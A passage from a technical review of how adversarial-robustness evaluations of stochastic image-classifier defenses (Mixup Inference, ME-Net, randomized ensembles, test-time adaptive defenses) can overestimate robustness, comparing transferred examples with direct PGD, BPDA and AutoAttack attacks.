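If $x$ contains a perturbation $\delta$, each blend contains $0.6\,\delta$, so a budget of 8/255 shrinks to 4.8/255. The original image shrinks by the same factor, so this helps less than the smaller budget suggests. Pang and colleagues also argued that a perturbation made for one image should lose its effect on a very different blend, and that such varied randomness would be hard to attack directly.

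Mixup Inference mostly tests its defense with oblivious attacks, which run up to 200 steps of PGD on the undefended network. The tests use 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The strongest network was trained with both mixup and adversarial training. The paper also tests simpler random transformations in front of the same network.

| Added in front of the network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on oblivious examples |
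|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.7% | 42.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 84.7% | 53.5% |
| Random rotation | 83.4% | 55.9% |
| Random transformation of Xie and colleagues | 82.1% | 57.9% |
| Random transformation of Guo and colleagues | 83.9% | 60.3% |
| Mixup Inference | 84.2% | 63.3% |

Every random component gained at least 11 points. Two of them, defenses that direct attacks had already broken on ordinary networks, gained 15 and 18 points. Mixup Inference's 21-point gain was therefore weak evidence that the new defense was any different.

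Pang and colleagues also ran an attack that took the defense into account, which left accuracy at about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues found this suspicious, because an adaptive attack should almost always do much better than one that ignores the defense. They ran PGD through the whole defense for 50 steps of size 1/255, with new mixing images at every step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%.

Evaluating with the oblivious examples had therefore overestimated robust accuracy by at least 19 points. These examples lowered the defended model's accuracy by 21 points from its clean level, about half of the 40-point drop caused by the attack through the defense. Under that attack, the defended model is 1.4 points more accurate than the undefended network, and even this difference may come from the number of attack steps. After 50 steps of PGD instead of 200, the undefended network still had 43.5% accuracy.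 On clean images, the defense lowers accuracy by 5.5 points.

Tramèr and colleagues remark that they did not need EOT. Each prediction pools about 15 blends, so a gradient computed through one prediction in effect averages over about 15 random draws.

### Averaging perturbations instead of gradients

The attack that left 57% accuracy also averaged over the randomness, but it averaged finished perturbations when it should have averaged gradients at each step. Pang and colleagues' appendix describes a single PGD attack that averages gradients at each step, while their main text describes making several perturbations separately and then averaging them. Tramèr and colleagues found that the source code uses the second method.

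To see what this loses, consider one pixel. Suppose that PGD pushes it to $+\varepsilon$ in a share $p$ of the runs and to $-\varepsilon$ in the others. The averaged perturbation changes the pixel by

$$p\,\varepsilon - (1-p)\,\varepsilon = (2p-1)\,\varepsilon.$$

If 60% of the runs agree on the direction, the pixel moves by only $0.2\,\varepsilon$, and the attack leaves four fifths of its budget for that pixel unused. More runs don't help, since they only make the estimate of $0.2\,\varepsilon$ more precise. An attack that averages gradients takes the sign of the average at every step, so the pixel moves by a full step however narrow the majority. If the average keeps pointing the same way, the pixel ends up at $+\varepsilon$.

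Scaling the averaged perturbation back up to the full budget would fix only part of this, because separate runs can also push the image toward different wrong classes. If one perturbation makes the network classify a cat as a dog and another makes it classify the cat as a deer, the network may still classify the image halfway between them as a cat. The attack never computes a gradient at that halfway image, so it cannot correct the problem. Averaging gradients instead uses all the draws to update one shared image and recomputes the direction after every step.

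### ME-Net

*ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest. The reconstruction assumes that the image, treated as a matrix, has low rank, meaning that a few simple patterns of rows and columns account for most of it. For about 90% of CIFAR-10 images, fewer than five patterns capture at least 90% of the image's energy (the sum of its squared pixel values). An adversarial perturbation presumably lacks this structure, so the hope is that deletion and reconstruction destroy it.

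Two of the reconstruction methods are relevant here. Universal singular value thresholding (USVT) is fast. It splits the matrix into patterns of decreasing strength and discards the weak ones. Nuclear-norm minimization takes about a second per image. It searches among matrices that roughly match the remaining pixels for the one with the smallest total pattern strength. In both versions, the network trains on ten reconstructions of each training image, and each prediction uses one new random mask (the choice of pixels to delete).

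Yang and colleagues attacked the trained network alone, without the deletion and reconstruction. They also attacked the full defense with BPDA, treating the preprocessing as the identity on the backward pass. These are their CIFAR-10 results for 40 steps of PGD on networks without adversarial training.

| Pixels kept | Clean accuracy | Examples made on the network alone | BPDA through the defense |
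|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 94.9% | 82.9% | 26.8% |
| 60–80% | 92.1% | 79.6% | 37.8% |
| 40–60% | 89.2% | 76.4% | 45.5% |

The three versions rank in opposite order under oblivious examples and under BPDA. Oblivious examples lower each version's accuracy by 12 to 13 points, so the versions rank as they do on clean images. An evaluator who used these examples to choose a version would have picked the one that did worst under BPDA.

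The accuracy figures under BPDA were also too high, because the attack used only one mask per step. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced this attack on the USVT version with 200 steps, which left 35% accuracy. When they averaged the gradient over 40 masks at each step, accuracy fell to 15%. For a USVT version with adversarial training, the same change lowered accuracy from 50% to 32%. Adversarial training alone gives the same architecture more than 40% accuracy, so adding ME-Net seems to have made the model less robust. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used to make the training examples was too weak.

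In the original evaluation, increasing the attack from 100 to 1,000 steps lowered accuracy only from 41.6% to 40.8% for the version that keeps 40–60% of pixels. Each step was 2/255, so a pixel could cross its whole allowed range in eight steps. That step size is probably too large for a long attack to average out the randomness.

Yang and colleagues also designed two attacks specifically for ME-Net. One computed a perturbation for the reconstructed image and applied it to the original, and the other confined the perturbation to the image's strongest patterns. They left the model with 41.5% and 64.9% accuracy, respectively. Both attacks were weaker than plain BPDA, which left 40.8%, and this is the same warning sign as with Mixup Inference.

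### From a cheap version to a costly one

Tramèr and colleagues developed their attack on USVT and turned to the nuclear-norm version last because it was slow. With 40 masks per step and 200 steps, an attack needs 8,000 reconstructions per image. At a second each, that is more than two hours per image, or about 93 days of processor time for 1,000 images. Scoring 1,000 stored examples once takes about 17 minutes. Tramèr and colleagues therefore ran no new adaptive experiments on this version and "simply used the best attack we found for the USVT model". This reduced accuracy to 13%, whereas the oblivious examples of Yang and colleagues had left it at 76% to 83%. The comparison is rough because Tramèr and colleagues trained their own copy of the network, but no plausible difference between copies would explain a gap of over 60 points.

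They probably reran the attack procedure on the nuclear-norm model instead of reusing the images they had made on USVT. They say they tested "BPDA+EOT", which is the name of a procedure, on the new model. The code for *ME-Net* takes the reconstruction method as a setting, so switching would have been easy. A rerun on 100 images would take about nine days of processor time, which is feasible on a machine with many cores. Still, their wording doesn't rule out reused examples.

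If they reran the procedure, 13% is the result of a full attack whose settings came from a similar model. A high accuracy would then have been some evidence that the more computationally intensive version was more robust, although badly chosen settings could also have caused it. If they reused the images, 13% is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, and the examples transferred with no visible loss, since they had reduced accuracy to 15% on USVT. A high accuracy on reused images would have been very weak evidence of robustness. Because accuracy was so low, the defense fails in either case.

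There were also good reasons to expect the attack to carry over. The two versions share the random mask and the training method. Tramèr and colleagues found that USVT hardly changes a masked CIFAR-10 image, so most of that version's effect comes from the mask. Under one white-box attack by Yang and colleagues, accuracy was 51.9% with USVT and 52.8% with nuclear-norm minimization.

A later evaluation clearly did reuse examples from a configuration that needs less computation. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined nine defenses that run an optimization on every test image. One of them, by Wu and colleagues, starts from a random point near the image and takes 20 gradient steps meant to weaken wrong predictions more than correct ones. A prediction takes 41 forward or backward passes through the network with 20 steps,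 but 11 with five. Croce, Gowal and colleagues therefore made adversarial examples on a five-step version, averaging over four draws, and tested them on the full defense.

| Network | Accuracy without the defense | Defended, examples from the undefended network | Defended, examples from the five-step version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.1% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.6% |
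| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.8% |

With adversarial examples from the undefended network, the defense appeared to add 3 to 9 points. Examples from the five-step version removed nearly all of this gain on two networks and more than all of it on the third. The five-step version was therefore a much better source of examples than the undefended network, and it uses about a quarter of the full defense's computation per prediction. The table does not show how much stronger an attack on all 20 steps would be.

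### The base classifier as a yardstick

To find out why their attack on USVT had left accuracy at 15%, Tramèr and colleagues attacked the trained network without its preprocessing. They could not push its accuracy below 10%. An ordinary network would have fallen to about zero, so training on masked and reconstructed images had apparently made the network itself a little robust. They concluded that a better attack on the full defense was unlikely to lower accuracy much further.

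This is a sensible check on where the remaining accuracy comes from. The network alone keeps 10% accuracy, which leaves only five of the 15 points to explain. If it had fallen to zero, the preprocessing would have had to account for all 15, and a weak attack would have been a more likely explanation, given how similar defenses had fared.

But the 10% is itself the result of an attack, so it isn't a lower bound, and the paper leaves open whether a stronger attack could reduce it. The preprocessing can also do harm. Tramèr and colleagues saw ME-Net misclassify inputs simply because it had drawn a bad mask. Of the nine defenses that Croce and colleagues tested, five used a network that was already robust. None of the five improved its network's robustness, and four reduced it. An evaluator who stops when the defended model has fallen to the level of the undefended one may therefore stop too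 early. Tramèr and colleagues stopped at 43.9% on Mixup Inference because of the computation involved, and thought that more steps or repetitions would probably lower it further.

### Defenses that adapt at test time

The nine defenses either modify the input before classifying it or adjust the network for each input. For example, the defense by Hwang and colleagues takes ten gradient steps to modify the image so that a second network, which detects adversarial examples, will classify the image as clean. Only three of the nine are random, but the others are relevant here because evaluators often attacked the static model (the network without the adaptation) and reused the adversarial examples against the full defense.

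For eight of the nine defenses, Croce and colleagues report such a test, either their own or one by the defense's creators. The table names each defense after its first author. All results are for CIFAR-10, at 2/255 for Chen and 8/255 for the rest.

| Defense | Static model | Defended, examples from a static model | Defended, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang | 53.9% | 52.2% | 57.8% |
| Alfarra | 63.7% | 63.7% | 66.6% |
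| Wu | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.1% |
| Mao | 59.4% | 63.9% | 58.4% |
| Hwang | 49.3% | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| Chen | 0.0% | 34.5% | 5.6% |
| Shi | 0.0% | 54.5% | 3.7% |
| Qian | 7.7% | 65.1% | 12.6% |

Some of the entries are not fully comparable. Wu's direct attack targets the five-step version, Kang's is the original AutoAttack evaluation, and Alfarra's is RayS, a search that uses only the predicted label. Shi's reused examples come from a one-step attack, and Qian's from several different static models. Chen's defense allows the fairest comparison. Croce and colleagues used 20 steps of PGD in both cases, which left 34.5% accuracy when run on the static model and 9.5% when run on the defense with BPDA.

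In the six cases where the direct attack did better, reuse overestimated accuracy by 5 to 12 points when the static model was already robust and by 29 to 52 points when it had almost no robustness. Hwang's defense shows the same difference on its own. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, its static model had 10.5% accuracy under attack. Adversarial examples made on that model left the defended version with 62.0% accuracy, while direct attacks left it with 29.1%, or 25.0% with more steps. Mixup Inference and ME-Net also fit this pattern.

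Part of the reason is that an evaluation can overestimate accuracy by more when the true value is near zero. Another likely reason is that an attack can fool a fragile network in many ways, and its objective doesn't favor the ones that also work against the defense. There are fewer ways to fool a robust network, so attacks on its defended and undefended versions have more in common.

Reused examples were more effective than direct attacks against two defenses. Alfarra's defense takes two steps that raise the network's confidence in whatever label it already predicts. This almost never changes the label, so nearly every example that fools the static model also fools the defended one. The raised confidence mainly causes gradient masking, which explains why the direct attacks in the original evaluation left accuracy at 79.2%. Kang's defense adds a layer designed to bring slightly different inputs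 to the same stable state. On a larger version of this defense, AutoAttack left accuracy at 71.3% in the original evaluation, while examples from the static model left it at 65.0%. Counting an image as fooled if either attack succeeded lowered accuracy to 64.2%.

Kang and colleagues had tried reusing examples, but a default setting in AutoAttack made the test unreliable. When the attack fails on an image, or the model already gets the image wrong, AutoAttack returns the original image unchanged. A robust static model resists the attack on most images, so most of the reused "adversarial examples" are clean. Croce and colleagues instead used APGD, the form of PGD inside AutoAttack, and kept the image with the highest loss even if it had not fooled the static model. Such an image is often close to the decision boundary, and the defense can move it across. On Kang's defense, this lowered accuracy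 from 60.9% to 52.2%, turning an apparent 7-point gain over the static model into a small loss. The same problem had added about 3 points to the results for the defenses by Mao and Wu, and it explains why plain PGD had seemed stronger than AutoAttack in both original papers.

The undefended version of a model isn't always the best source of adversarial examples for attacking the defended one, either. Qian and colleagues found that examples from their own static model were weaker against their defense than examples from an unrelated, adversarially trained network. Croce and colleagues took this as a sign of gradient masking in the static model, so they raised the number of restarts to 100 and attacked the full defense directly, which reduced its accuracy to 12.6%. They recommend also trying other robust networks as sources, and attacking the full defense directly wherever possible.

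## Randomized ensembles with a denoising front end

Adversarial examples from an undefended model usually make a defense look stronger than it is. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) describe a stochastic defense that such examples fooled far more often than the standard direct test did. On CIFAR-10, one version kept about 91% accuracy under AutoAttack but 18% on examples made on an undefended model. They present the defense as a case study of how AutoAttack can fail and don't claim that the defense offers any protection.

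### A front end that changes almost nothing

The defense places a small network, the front end, before an ordinary image classifier. The front end is a DnCNN, a convolutional network designed to remove noise from photographs. A skip connection carries the image past its layers, so the layers only compute a correction. With $f$ for the front end, $g$ for the correction and $h$ for the classifier, the full model computes

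$$h(f(x)), \quad \text{where} \quad f(x) = x + g(x).$$

Boytsov and colleagues froze the classifier and adversarially trained the front end. They used a learning rate of around one millionth and trained for at most one pass through the data, whereas adversarial training normally takes dozens. The trained front end left images nearly unchanged, and accuracy on clean images stayed within about two points of the original.

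Gradient attacks, however, almost entirely failed against the front end. PGD with 50 steps and five restarts reduced a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the same network with a front end kept 88%. The recipe had this effect on three datasets and several types of network.

A correction can be tiny and still ruin the gradient, because the gradient depends on how quickly the correction changes as the image changes. Here is an invented example for a single pixel with values between 0 and 1:

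$$f(x) = x + 0.001\sin(5000x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 5\cos(5000x).$$

The correction never exceeds 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. But its derivative swings between −4 and 6 and is negative for 44% of pixel values, so an attack that follows it often moves the pixel the wrong way. Boytsov and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this explanation. In the models with front ends, gradients neither vanished nor overflowed, but their extreme values were 10 to 100 times larger than in ordinary models. Training may produce such a front end because PGD also generated the training examples, so the front end could lower its training loss by making PGD fail.

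An attacker can get around the front end in two ways. With BPDA, the attacker takes each gradient from the bare classifier, as if the front end did nothing. With reuse, the attacker runs APGD on the bare classifier and submits the finished images to the full model. Stored examples carry over because their success depends only on the model's output, and the two models have nearly the same output:

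$$h(f(x+\delta)) \approx h(x+\delta).$$

The two models' gradients can differ completely without affecting this. Random resizing is different because it moves the pixels.

### Why the defense also needs randomness

The front end alone would not withstand the full AutoAttack package, which includes Square Attack, an attack that uses no gradients. Square Attack reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-18 with a front end to 1%. Boytsov and colleagues therefore trained three such models and picked one at random for every query. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that increase the loss. If the model varies between queries, the loss can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the change.

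The table shows CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 classifiers without adversarial training, at a budget of 8/255. Boytsov and colleagues skipped BPDA where PGD had already worked.

| Model | Clean | PGD | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 91% | 0% | 1% | – |
| One classifier with a front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Three classifiers, one picked at random | 92% | 2% | 76% | – |
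| Three with front ends, one picked at random | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end blocks PGD and the random choice blocks Square Attack, so the ensemble resists both even though its classifiers are no more robust than before. The same construction with vision transformers kept 74% accuracy under AutoAttack with EOT and Square Attack. This was similar to the 71.1% of the best CIFAR-10 model at the time on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. BPDA reduced the vision transformer ensemble's accuracy to 1%.

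An evaluator can also run into this problem by accident. In PyTorch, a common programming library, a model left in training mode may keep dropping units at random, which makes it behave like a random ensemble. AutoAttack prints a warning, which Boytsov and colleagues call easy to miss, and recommends its version for random models. That version contains only gradient attacks, which this kind of front end blocks.

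### AutoAttack compared with reused examples

Boytsov and colleagues also added front ends to classifiers already adversarially trained with budgets of 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255. They attacked all of these models with a budget of 8/255 on 500 CIFAR-10 images. For the ensembles, they added Square Attack to the random version of AutoAttack.

| Model | Training budget | Clean | AutoAttack | Examples from bare classifiers |
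|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 2/255 | 95.2% | 41.0 ± 4.3% | 15.2 ± 3.2% |
| Single | 4/255 | 92.2% | 56.4 ± 4.4% | 32.6 ± 4.1% |
| Single | 8/255 | 84.8% | 60.8 ± 4.3% | 43.6 ± 4.4% |
| Random ensemble | 2/255 | 94.4% | 90.8 ± 2.5% | 18.2 ± 3.6% |
| Random ensemble | 4/255 | 92.2% | 89.0 ± 2.8% | 35.6 ± 4.3% |
| Random ensemble | 8/255 | 84.8% | 80.2 ± 3.5% | 45.2 ± 4.4% |

The paper labels these as 99% intervals, but their widths are about right for 95% intervals with 500 images. A 99% interval around 90.8% would be about ± 3.3 points. The gaps here are too large for this to matter.

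AutoAttack overestimated the ensembles' robust accuracy by at least 73, 53 and 35 points. The reused examples suggest that it also ranked them in the wrong order, with the most weakly trained ensemble first. EOT didn't help much, because averaging over draws removes noise from the random choice of model but doesn't fix the gradient of each front end.

On the reused examples, the ensembles did only 1.6 to 3 points better than the single models, which is within the margin of error. Accuracy rises with the training budget, which is consistent with all of it coming from the classifiers' adversarial training. These figures are only upper bounds. Since the front end hardly alters the image, it probably adds little robustness, and a stronger attack on the classifiers alone should be the easiest way to lower these bounds.

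### Shared and different architectures

Boytsov and colleagues then checked whether random ensembles defeat AutoAttack even without front ends. They first used ensembles whose three members shared an architecture and had no adversarial training. Plain PGD, with one randomly chosen member per step and no EOT, reduced all of these ensembles to 3% accuracy or less on CIFAR-10. The researchers had not expected this, and concluded that PGD finds examples that fool all three members because the members share an architecture.

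They next built ensembles from three architectures: a ResNet-152, a wide ResNet and a vision transformer. This time they used adversarial training on the members.

| Training budget | PGD on each member, average | PGD on the random ensemble | AutoAttack on the random ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 30% | 64% | 29% |
| 4/255 | 47% | 67% | 42% |
| 8/255 | 52% | 64% | 47% |

At 2/255, plain PGD left the mixed ensemble with more than twice the accuracy that its members had when attacked separately. AutoAttack removed the whole gain. It averages 20 gradients per step, with six or seven coming from each of the three members on average, so almost every step uses gradients from all three. Each plain PGD step uses only one member's gradient. If the members have different weaknesses, a step that increases one member's loss may leave the others' loss unchanged or even reduce it.

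This suggests that attacks on similar siblings need less averaging, and that an example made on one of them is more likely to work on the rest. The evidence is indirect, because PGD took gradients from all three members and Boytsov and colleagues did not test examples made on one member alone. The two experiments also differ in both training and architecture. Testing an adversarially trained ensemble with a shared architecture would have separated the two explanations.

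Training seems to matter, since the gap between the first two columns shrinks from 34 points to 20 and then 12 as the training budget grows. This may be because networks with strong adversarial training have fewer weaknesses and share more of them. Other defenders have trained ensemble members specifically so that adversarial examples don't transfer between them.

On ImageNet, Square Attack reduced an ordinary random ensemble of ResNet-18s to 2% accuracy, the same as a single ResNet-18, although random choice had blocked the attack on CIFAR-10. This would make sense if all three members were copies of the same publicly available network, because choosing among them at random would then change nothing. With front ends, the ensemble kept 48% accuracy. If the members were copies, the front ends' three nearly invisible corrections were enough to disrupt Square Attack, but examples that bypassed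 the front ends would still have worked on every member.

### Transfer as a test for gradient masking

If accuracy on transferred examples, $T$, is lower than accuracy under a direct attack, $D$, the direct attack is flawed and overestimates robust accuracy by at least $D - T$. Researchers usually suspect gradient masking, but too few steps or an unsuitable loss can have the same effect, so the cause needs a separate check. Boytsov and colleagues found two more signs of masking. Gradient attacks did not reduce accuracy to zero even when the attacker could change every pixel without limit. PGD was also more effective with gradients estimated by querying the model than with exact gradients, the reverse of the result on ordinary networks with adversarial training.

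The opposite result, where the direct attack does more damage, is much less informative. The direct attack may be good, or it may be poor and the transferred examples even worse, as with the original attacks on ME-Net.

Defenders have nevertheless cited this result in support of their defenses. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tests two defenses modeled on biological vision against PGD and against examples transferred from a standard ResNet. PGD did more damage, which the paper takes as a sign that the defenses' gradients are sound. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) includes the same comparison among its sanity checks. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also uses it, but reports that transfer drops when the source and target have different architectures. Transfer can therefore be weak because the source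 is too different, whether or not the target's gradients are sound.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) criticizes existing tests for giving mostly yes-or-no answers and proposes measuring the degree of masking. The difference $D - T$ is a crude measure of that degree, though it depends heavily on the source.

A more direct approach is to test the attack on a model with known adversarial examples. Zimmerman and colleagues devised such a test, in which the evaluator retrains a model's last layer so that every input has an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should find nearly all of them. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, the attack in that defense's original evaluation passed this test only 60% of the time.

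### Sources without the component that masks gradients

"Ensemble everything everywhere" combines its layers' class scores through an operation called CrossMax. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers from that class's scores. It outputs the third-highest result for each class. Most layers therefore have no influence on a given class's score for a given image, and a small change to the image can change which layers do.

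The re-evaluation attacked a copy of the defense that used a simple average instead of CrossMax. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the full defense had 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 54.0% under a direct 500-step PGD attack, but 32.6% on adversarial examples made against the copy. Using EOT on the copy lowered this to 27.5%, and more draws, more steps and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. Accuracy was 10.9% when an image counted as broken if either this attack or a similar one based on APGD succeeded. The strongest attack was a transfer attack that never followed the gradient of the full defense.

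An earlier version of the re-evaluation had a bug that let changes to the images exceed the budget, because each stage of the attack measured its limit from the previous stage's output. The corrected version saved the finished images and scored them in a separate program. This is good practice for any evaluation that reuses examples, since an image outside the budget gives no bound on robust accuracy.

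In *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations*, Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2020) found a similar attack on their own defense. The defense's encoder cuts the image into small overlapping patches and compares each with 500 learned patterns. It keeps the 50 strongest matches, randomly drops 95% of those, and reduces the rest to plus, minus or zero. A decoder turns the result into an image-sized output, which a classifier labels.

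The decoder and classifier normally train together, so the decoder's output need not look like the original image. For the source model, Bakiskan and colleagues kept the encoder but trained the decoder to reproduce the image. The encoder and decoder together were then close to the identity function, so BPDA could treat them as the identity. Applied directly to each model, this attack reduced the source model to 30.0% accuracy but left the real defense at 79.5%, almost its clean accuracy. The examples it produced on the source model reduced the real defense to 39.5%, compared with 61.3% for the best direct attack, which used 40 draws per step.

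They also removed parts of the encoder one at a time.

| Version | Clean | Direct attack | Best transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.1% | 61.3% | 39.5% |
| Without the reduction to plus, minus or zero | 81.7% | 38.5% | 38.0% |
| Without random dropping | 76.9% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| Without selecting the strongest matches | 65.7% | 23.4% | 30.0% |

Reducing the matches to plus, minus or zero adds 23 points of robust accuracy under the direct attack but less than 2 under transfer, so most of the apparent benefit was probably gradient masking. The version without random dropping looks almost invulnerable under the direct attack but weaker than the complete defense under transfer. Even examples from an unrelated, adversarially trained classifier lowered the complete defense's accuracy more than the direct attack did, to 57.8%. Bakiskan and colleagues reported 39.5% accuracy for their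 defense, slightly below the 42% to 46% of the adversarially trained networks they compared it with.

Adversarial examples can transfer less well when the source model is trained with the same kind of noise as the defense. *Output Randomization* (2021) tests a CIFAR-10 model trained with strong random noise on its outputs. The attacker trains a substitute with the same architecture and data. Examples from a substitute trained without noise were very successful, but those from a substitute trained with noise were far less so. Training with noise probably spoils the substitute's gradients as well.

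### Two tests with more distant sources

*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes a defense that combines adversarial training with random noise in the network's internal features and takes a majority vote over 100 draws. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 77.7% on clean images and 51.0% under the strongest combination of direct attacks. On adversarial examples made for a normally trained network of the same architecture, its accuracy was about 76%. Addepalli and colleagues took the greater strength of the direct attacks as evidence that their defense does not mask gradients.

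But these examples lowered accuracy by less than two points, so they could hardly have exposed a weak direct attack. They did about as little damage to a deterministic network with adversarial training, whose accuracy fell from 80.6% to 78.9% under transferred PGD examples and to 49.8% under direct attacks. Examples made on a normally trained network seem to typically transfer poorly to adversarially trained ones. Square Attack also did less damage than the direct attacks, leaving the stochastic defense at 70.4%, but it left the deterministic network at only 55.5%. The random features may have hindered Square Attack, as the random choice of model did for Boytsov and colleagues.

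The paper has better evidence for the defense elsewhere. Direct attacks with the noise switched off left 50.6% accuracy, nearly the same as with noise. Averaging gradients over up to 100 draws did not strengthen PGD either. The 51.0% figure is therefore plausible, and most of it probably comes from adversarial training. Examples made on the noise-free version would have been a much better transfer test.

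A test with an even more distant source gave the opposite result. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) proposes oscillatory predictive learning. Its network's units act like small arrows that pull their neighbors into alignment over several steps. The arrows start in random directions, which makes the model stochastic. Before learning to classify, the network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another.

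On CIFAR-10, the defense had 86.8% clean accuracy and 76.6% under AutoAttack with 20 draws per step. PGD examples from a separate ResNet-50, which has a different architecture and almost no robustness of its own, lowered accuracy to 70.6% and so were more effective than the direct attack. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further, but they still give 76.6% as the main result and claim a 5.3-point lead over the best earlier stochastic defense in their comparison. That defense had 71.3%, so the transferred examples alone remove the lead.

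Counting an image as broken when either of the two attacks succeeds might lower accuracy further, to about 60% if they fooled entirely different images. Square Attack did less damage than AutoAttack, leaving 81.8% accuracy, and Habibi and colleagues regard this as a sign that the gradients are informative. This is weak evidence when the model is random. Square Attack also left 76% accuracy on Boytsov and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 ensemble, which PGD reduced to 2%.

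The same oscillating network without the prediction stage passed the transfer test, with 65.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 67.1% on the ResNet-50 examples. But those examples lowered its accuracy by 18 points, compared with less than two for the networks that Addepalli and colleagues tested. AutoAttack may also be weak here, since it lowered accuracy by only about two points more than examples from a very different model. Habibi and colleagues mention a deterministic variant whose arrows start in fixed directions. It shares far more with the random model than a ResNet-50 does, so it would be an obvious next source of examples, although its gradients may be just as misleading if the oscillating units cause the masking.

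## Ensembles trained to resist each other's adversarial examples

An ensemble that picks one of its networks at random is harder to attack if adversarial examples made on one network fail on the others. Some defenders therefore train the networks to resist each other's adversarial examples. Examples reused from one network will then usually fail on the rest, but there may still be a single perturbation that fools all of them.

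Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, proposed training many networks from different random starting weights and picking one for each query. They expected adversarial examples to transfer poorly between the networks if the weights were widely spread. They assumed that the attacker knows one network completely and the others stay secret, whereas evaluators of stochastic defenses usually assume that the attacker knows the whole set. They also tried adding small random noise to the weights of one network. This raised accuracy on adversarial examples by as much as 74.2%, but only when the attacker looked for the smallest change that fools the network. Such an attack produces examples as fragile as those in the original test of JEM.

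### The game-theoretic argument

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, give a theoretical reason to choose a classifier at random. They treat the problem as a game in which the defender picks a classifier and the attacker picks a perturbation for each input. The attacker gains when the classifier is wrong and receives a small penalty for changing inputs.

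Against a fixed classifier, the best attack moves inputs near the decision boundary to the other side. The defender can relabel the region where they land, but this moves the boundary and exposes other inputs, so the attacker changes the attack. Pinot and colleagues prove that no fixed classifier and fixed attack are best responses to each other. An attack designed to work on any classifier is therefore weaker than one tailored to a known classifier.

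If the defender instead switches at random between the original classifier and the relabeled one, many attacks work only part of the time. In one illustration, the attacker can fool the original classifier on eight points, and adversarial training reduces this to seven. With an even random mix, two of the eight attacks always work, the other six work half the time, and three new attacks also work half the time, so an average of 6.5 attacks succeed (2 + 3 + 1.5).

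Pinot and colleagues prove that such a mix can improve on any deterministic classifier. The proof assumes two classes, a penalty on the attacker, and an added classifier that is an exact best response to the attack. A trained network only approximates that response.

### Boosted adversarial training

Their practical method, boosted adversarial training, builds an ensemble of two networks, called the main network and the partner here:

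1. Train the main network with adversarial training.
2. Run PGD on the main network to perturb every training image, and keep the correct labels.
3. Train the partner on these perturbed images in the ordinary way.
4. For each query, use the main network with 80% probability and the partner with 20%.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Pinot and colleagues reported 55% accuracy under PGD, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 26% to 40%. When Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) repeated the method with small ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, accuracy under the same kind of attack rose from 45.7% to 61.1%.

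Adversarial examples reused between these two networks will look weak, because the partner is trained on adversarial examples made on the main network. But the partner has almost no robustness to attacks aimed at it directly, which reduced its accuracy to 0% in Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests on four datasets.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, tested reused examples on their own version of the ensemble. The ensemble correctly classified 54.6% of the examples made on the main network, while a single adversarially trained network had 45.1% accuracy under attack. If they also used the main network 80% of the time, the partner must have classified about 93% of these examples correctly, which is more than the ensemble's 79% on clean images. PGD uses the correct label to choose its steps, so its perturbations may contain traces of the label that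 the partner learned to detect.

### Two classifiers and one budget

A small example shows why failed transfer reveals little. Suppose an ensemble picks classifier A or B with equal probability, and the attacker can add any perturbation vector of length 1 or less. Each classifier has its own direction and makes a mistake once the perturbation's component along that direction reaches 0.6.

The strongest attack on A alone uses the whole budget along A's direction. If A's and B's directions are an angle $\theta$ apart, this perturbation has a component of $\cos\theta$ along B's direction. The best joint attack points halfway between the two directions and has a component of $\cos(\theta/2)$ along each.

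| Angle | Attack on A reaches on B | Joint attack reaches on both | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.707 | 0.924 | 0% |
| 90° | 0 | 0.707 | 0% |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

At both 90 and 120 degrees, an example made on A doesn't fool B, so the ensemble has 50% accuracy on reused examples. At 90 degrees, the diagonal perturbation fools both classifiers and accuracy falls to zero. At 120 degrees, no allowed perturbation fools both, so accuracy stays at 50% even under the strongest attack. An evaluator therefore can't tell from failed transfer alone whether an ensemble has no robustness or is as robust as its accuracy on reused examples suggests.

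Adversarial examples stop transferring between the models when the angle reaches about 53 degrees, but the joint attack works up to about 106 degrees. Training that widened the angle from 50 to 100 degrees would therefore eliminate transfer but leave robust accuracy at zero.

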